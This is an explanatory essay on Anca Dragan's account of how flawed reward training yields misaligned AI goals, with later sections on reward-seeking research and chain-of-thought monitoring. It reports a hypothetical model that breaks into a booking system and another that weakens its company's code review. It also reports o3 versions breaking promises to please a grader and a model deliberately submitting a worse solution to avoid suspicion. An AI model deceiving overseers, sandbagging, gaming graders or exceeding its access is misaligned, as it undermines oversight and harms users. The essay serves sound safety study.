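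These are good reasons for a technical team to leave structural risks to others, but they are less persuasive for a whole company, which also decides when to release its models and how hard to compete. Competition even makes safeguards against misuse less effective, since an attacker turned away by one developer can go to another with weaker safeguards. Under the Framework, Google DeepMind may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, in which case releasing its own adds little risk. That is reasonable for any single release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them, and the resulting harm would be structural.

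## Her account of how misaligned goals become dangerous

Dragan has explained optimised misalignment in more detail than any other threat. In her October 2024 talk, she argued in three steps. Training gives a system a goal that is not quite what people want. The system then pursues that goal competently, even in situations unlike those it trained on. Severe harm follows because the system is good at achieving something people would object to. Dragan called this version oversimplified and said she didn't know whether it was the most important threat, but she had found it the easiest to explain to executives and other laboratories.

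The chatbots of 2024 already had slightly wrong goals. Besides overusing emojis, a model might occasionally switch languages because its reward model didn't reflect people's preference for consistency. But such a model doesn't look for new ways to produce emojis or change its plans when somebody blocks it. Dragan links these faults to severe risks because a better planner with the same kind of wrong goal might do both.

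### Where a wrong goal comes from

Raters can only judge what they see. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks a model to reserve a table at a full restaurant. The model breaks into the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, which rewards the break-in too. People who don't know the facts may also prefer answers that sound convincing, and someone with an addiction may reward a reply that feeds it. Dragan cited a study in which researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere used a task whose true reward they knew. After RLHF, the model performed worse, but human evaluators rated it more highly and found its work harder to judge.

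Other wrong goals arise because something harmful never appeared in training. At Berkeley, Dragan and her colleagues used the example of lava. A robot that has never encountered lava has no basis for judging it good or bad when it lies on the best path to the robot's goal. For a modern version, which she admitted sounded like science fiction, Dragan imagined a reward model that rewards happiness as users experience it. New science then makes it possible to build glasses through which the world looks wonderful. Raters never marked the glasses down, because they didn't exist during training, so handing them out becomes the best way to get a high score.

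Some features are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. A little persuasion can help a student learn, and a little power seeking can help an agent finish a task. Suppose x is the amount of persuasion and training covers only values from 0 to 1. The reward functions x and x − 0.1x² give 1 and 0.9 at x = 1, so raters would barely distinguish them. At x = 20, they give 20 and −20. If the reward model learns the first function, a capable system will keep adding persuasion long after people would want it to stop.

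Dragan said that all these problems depend on differences between training and later use, such as a longer time horizon, new actions or new information. That is true of the lava and persuasion examples, but the restaurant example doesn't quite fit, because the model breaks into the booking system during training.

### What raters' choices reveal

Engineers who learn a reward from ratings need a human model, an assumption about how people's choices reflect what they want. The usual one, known as the Bradley-Terry or Boltzmann model, treats people as noisily rational: they make mistakes, but the better an option is, the more often they choose it. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

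P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose A is the stolen reservation and B is an honest reply that the restaurant is full. A looks better by 1, so 73% of raters choose it. But the hidden break-in lowers A's value by 3, which makes A worse by 2, and informed raters would choose it only 12% of the time. An engineer who assumes that the raters saw everything will infer from the 73% that A is better by 1, and more ratings would only make the engineer more confident in that wrong number.

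In her December 2023 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan called the noisily rational model "completely wrong", though sometimes useful. She also reported that even an almost correct human model can lead to a catastrophically wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) for learning from demonstrations, where the learner watches what a person does instead of asking for ratings. They showed that when actions can vary continuously, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the human model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose reward the learner still gets badly wrong. The squared distance between the learned and true reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate parameters.

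This imaginary person is contrived, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because the small differences fall on exactly the actions the learner happens to observe. They exclude such cases with a condition called log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters vary, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

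E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

θ* is the true reward parameters and θ̃ is the learned ones. D, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far people's real behaviour departs from the human model. Halving D halves the limit on the expected error, so work on better human models is worthwhile.

Dragan said the condition "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". The supporting experiments are encouraging but simple. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which they tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the human model came closer to how they played, the learned reward improved, with no sudden failures. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and a chatbot's reward model can be wrong in far more ways.

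The stolen reservation doesn't depend on the contrived case. Given the true rewards, the usual human model makes a large error, predicting that 12% of people will choose A when 73% do. The bound also doesn't limit how much harm a system could do with a slightly wrong reward. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one, so they can't guarantee good behaviour in an environment they know nothing about.

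### The coding model

Dragan's fullest example, which she credits to Shah, concerns a model that writes changes to a company's software. The model gets good feedback when the company deploys one of its changes. It writes efficient code that easily passes tests, but some changes have subtle faults that reviewers miss. The reward model therefore learns to reward changes that the company deploys, whether or not they do what people want.

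At first this makes little difference, because people still check the work. Later, the company trusts the model enough to use it for AI research and temporarily lets it run experiments without a person checking every change. The best way for the model to get many changes deployed may then be to weaken the company's review process. The company could end up with a flood of unwanted changes, which Dragan compared to paperclips, and a system working against the people meant to oversee it.

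Dragan joked that some human engineers also aim to get changes deployed, because it helps them win promotion. Companies survive employing such engineers, which points to a gap in her example. A lot of useless code is a nuisance, and it becomes a severe harm only if the software controls something important or the system can use its new access elsewhere. She argues carefully that a system could have the wrong goal and plan competently, but says much less about how this would lead to severe harm. A company could prevent much of the damage by limiting what its models can access, even if their goals are slightly wrong.

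### Two objections

People often ask Dragan how a model could be smart enough to devise such a plan but "dumb enough not to understand that that's not what we want". As with the house of cards, she now expects a capable model to know that people would object. But it learns what people want by reading enormous amounts of text, while its goal comes from a reward model built on flawed ratings. Developers have no reliable way to turn that knowledge into the model's goal.

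A model can be more dangerous if it knows that people don't want what it is doing, because it then has a reason to hide its actions. If it believed that people wanted endless code changes, it would make them openly, and people would have plenty of chances to correct it.

This answers the objection well, but it gives a motive for deception without showing that deception is likely. A system has reason to hide its goal only if it expects to go undetected, and training might make it put honesty ahead of that goal. An ignorant system is also safer only if people notice its mistakes in time. Dragan's argument therefore depends on developers training systems to ask for oversight of consequential decisions.

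If the model has learned what people want, developers could ask it and train it on the answers. Dragan finds this "really promising", but in 2024 models still reversed their answers to moral questions when she changed the wording. This objection will weaken as models become more consistent, although a consistent answer may only be the one the model predicts its trainers will reward.

Other people doubt that a model could work out a clever new plan in an unfamiliar situation. Dragan agrees that without this ability "we're okay", but suggests several ways a model might acquire it. A model that learns to predict human behaviour might learn to infer people's goals and plan towards them, because much of what people do comes from such planning. Reinforcement learning would then only have to direct that ability towards a goal that looks good in training. Training on human behaviour might also produce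 a system with goals of its own, including power. Or developers might combine a model's predictions with a search through possible plans, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero does, and train it on many goals until it could plan for a new one without searching.

She says it would be very hard to prove that none of these will happen. That is a reason for precautions, but not evidence that any of them has happened. In 2024 she could point only to early research looking for signs of planning inside models.

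The objection has since become harder to rely on. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, described AI agents as working through long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy. The Gemini models that entered three companies' systems that May were also effective in a setting their testers hadn't intended, though probably because of a mistake rather than a wrong goal. Neither example shows a system pursuing one goal coherently across many situations, but both make it less plausible that incompetence will keep models harmless outside familiar conditions.

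### Keeping the system uncertain

When an audience member asked how to stop models taking a good thing too far, Dragan proposed keeping them uncertain about the reward function. Today's RLHF typically settles on a single best estimate of it. If a system in the persuasion example instead gave equal odds to x and x − 0.1x², its expected reward would be x − 0.05x², which is highest at x = 10, so it would stop there. A system certain that the reward was x would keep increasing persuasion indefinitely. But x = 10 is ten times the most persuasion anyone has rated, so the system should also ask before going that far.

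Dragan acknowledged that uncertainty doesn't help when feedback is systematically biased. If 73% of raters keep choosing the stolen reservation, every new batch of ratings makes the system more confident that stealing it was right. To remain properly uncertain, the system would have to consider that the raters might not have seen everything, which again requires a better model of humans. In 2023, she said she had made little progress on such models in years of trying, and hoped that large models' understanding of human behaviour would help.

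### Testing whose approval a model seeks

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tests whether reinforcement learning teaches models to seek approval from their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. A model that seeks this approval is hard to detect because it behaves like a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs under which the grader would reward something other than what the developer wanted.

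They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the copies then behaved differently, the researchers could see whose wishes the model followed.

They applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They began with trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents put any two of the other three in conflict, the results changed much less over training. The shift toward the grader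 was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

Another test required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

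The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports produced the same pattern.

These results support Dragan's claim that a model can know what people want and still do something else. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership condemned broken promises, called its own plan "explicit deception" and went ahead. The researchers also cite a case, reported by Anthropic, that is a small example of the concealment Dragan expects. A model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

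The experiment provides less evidence about long-term planning because the tasks were short, and it did not test the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Seeking approval also differs from wanting ever more deployed code, and in one way it is harder to correct. More varied training can teach a model that people don't want emojis everywhere, but a model that seeks approval will adapt to whatever the new training rewards. In another selected transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so asking a model about its loyalties may not reveal them.

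### Reading the model's reasoning

Dragan worries less about a model that plans in visible steps, which people can monitor. She called that "somewhat okay", but said "we can be in trouble" if the planning happens inside the network.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has Dragan among its 41 authors, explains why models might often plan in readable text. A chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself while it works on a problem. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which can perform only a limited number of consecutive computing steps between one word and the next. For longer reasoning, they have to store intermediate results in the text. A plan to cause severe harm and avoid detection would probably need many steps, so some of it should appear in the chain of thought, where a second AI system could flag it.

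The method can miss harmful acts, because some take little reasoning and a model might write down only the innocent parts of its reasoning. Across Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned the grader in only 30–32%, so they took some of these actions without mentioning it. Developers could also make the written reasoning less informative by training models to make it look good. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results and consider those results before adopting a new design.

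In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Shah and Dragan call the chain of thought a window into an AI's reasoning, through which people can watch for scheming and deception. They argue that "we must strive to keep that window open". The institute presents its essays as their authors' ideas, not Google's official view, so this one is better evidence of Dragan's own views than a paper with 41 authors.

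In September 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's Astra model showed how easily developers might lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that The Information had reported that Astra's new design could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The reported technique, recurrent depth, runs a model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can reason for longer before writing anything.

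Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

How much this matters depends on how much hidden reasoning the design allows. The forum post *Why OpenAI's Astra could make AI doom harder to prevent* suggests that OpenAI may have allowed only a little, but that competition could lead to more. Outsiders can't check this from a company's assurances. Building on a measure from Google DeepMind, Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to estimate how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. Redwood wants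 companies to share such information about their designs.

Later evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one design. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write in their chains of thought. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but the researchers conclude that monitoring will become harder as models grow more intelligent. The AI Security Institute reported in December that its own pre-release tests suggested the same.

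Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, suggests that models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor. If so, fewer models may have dangerous goals, but people will be less likely to notice the ones that do. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may also fall behind competitors that don't, so Dragan and Shah's window could close even if no single developer wants it to.
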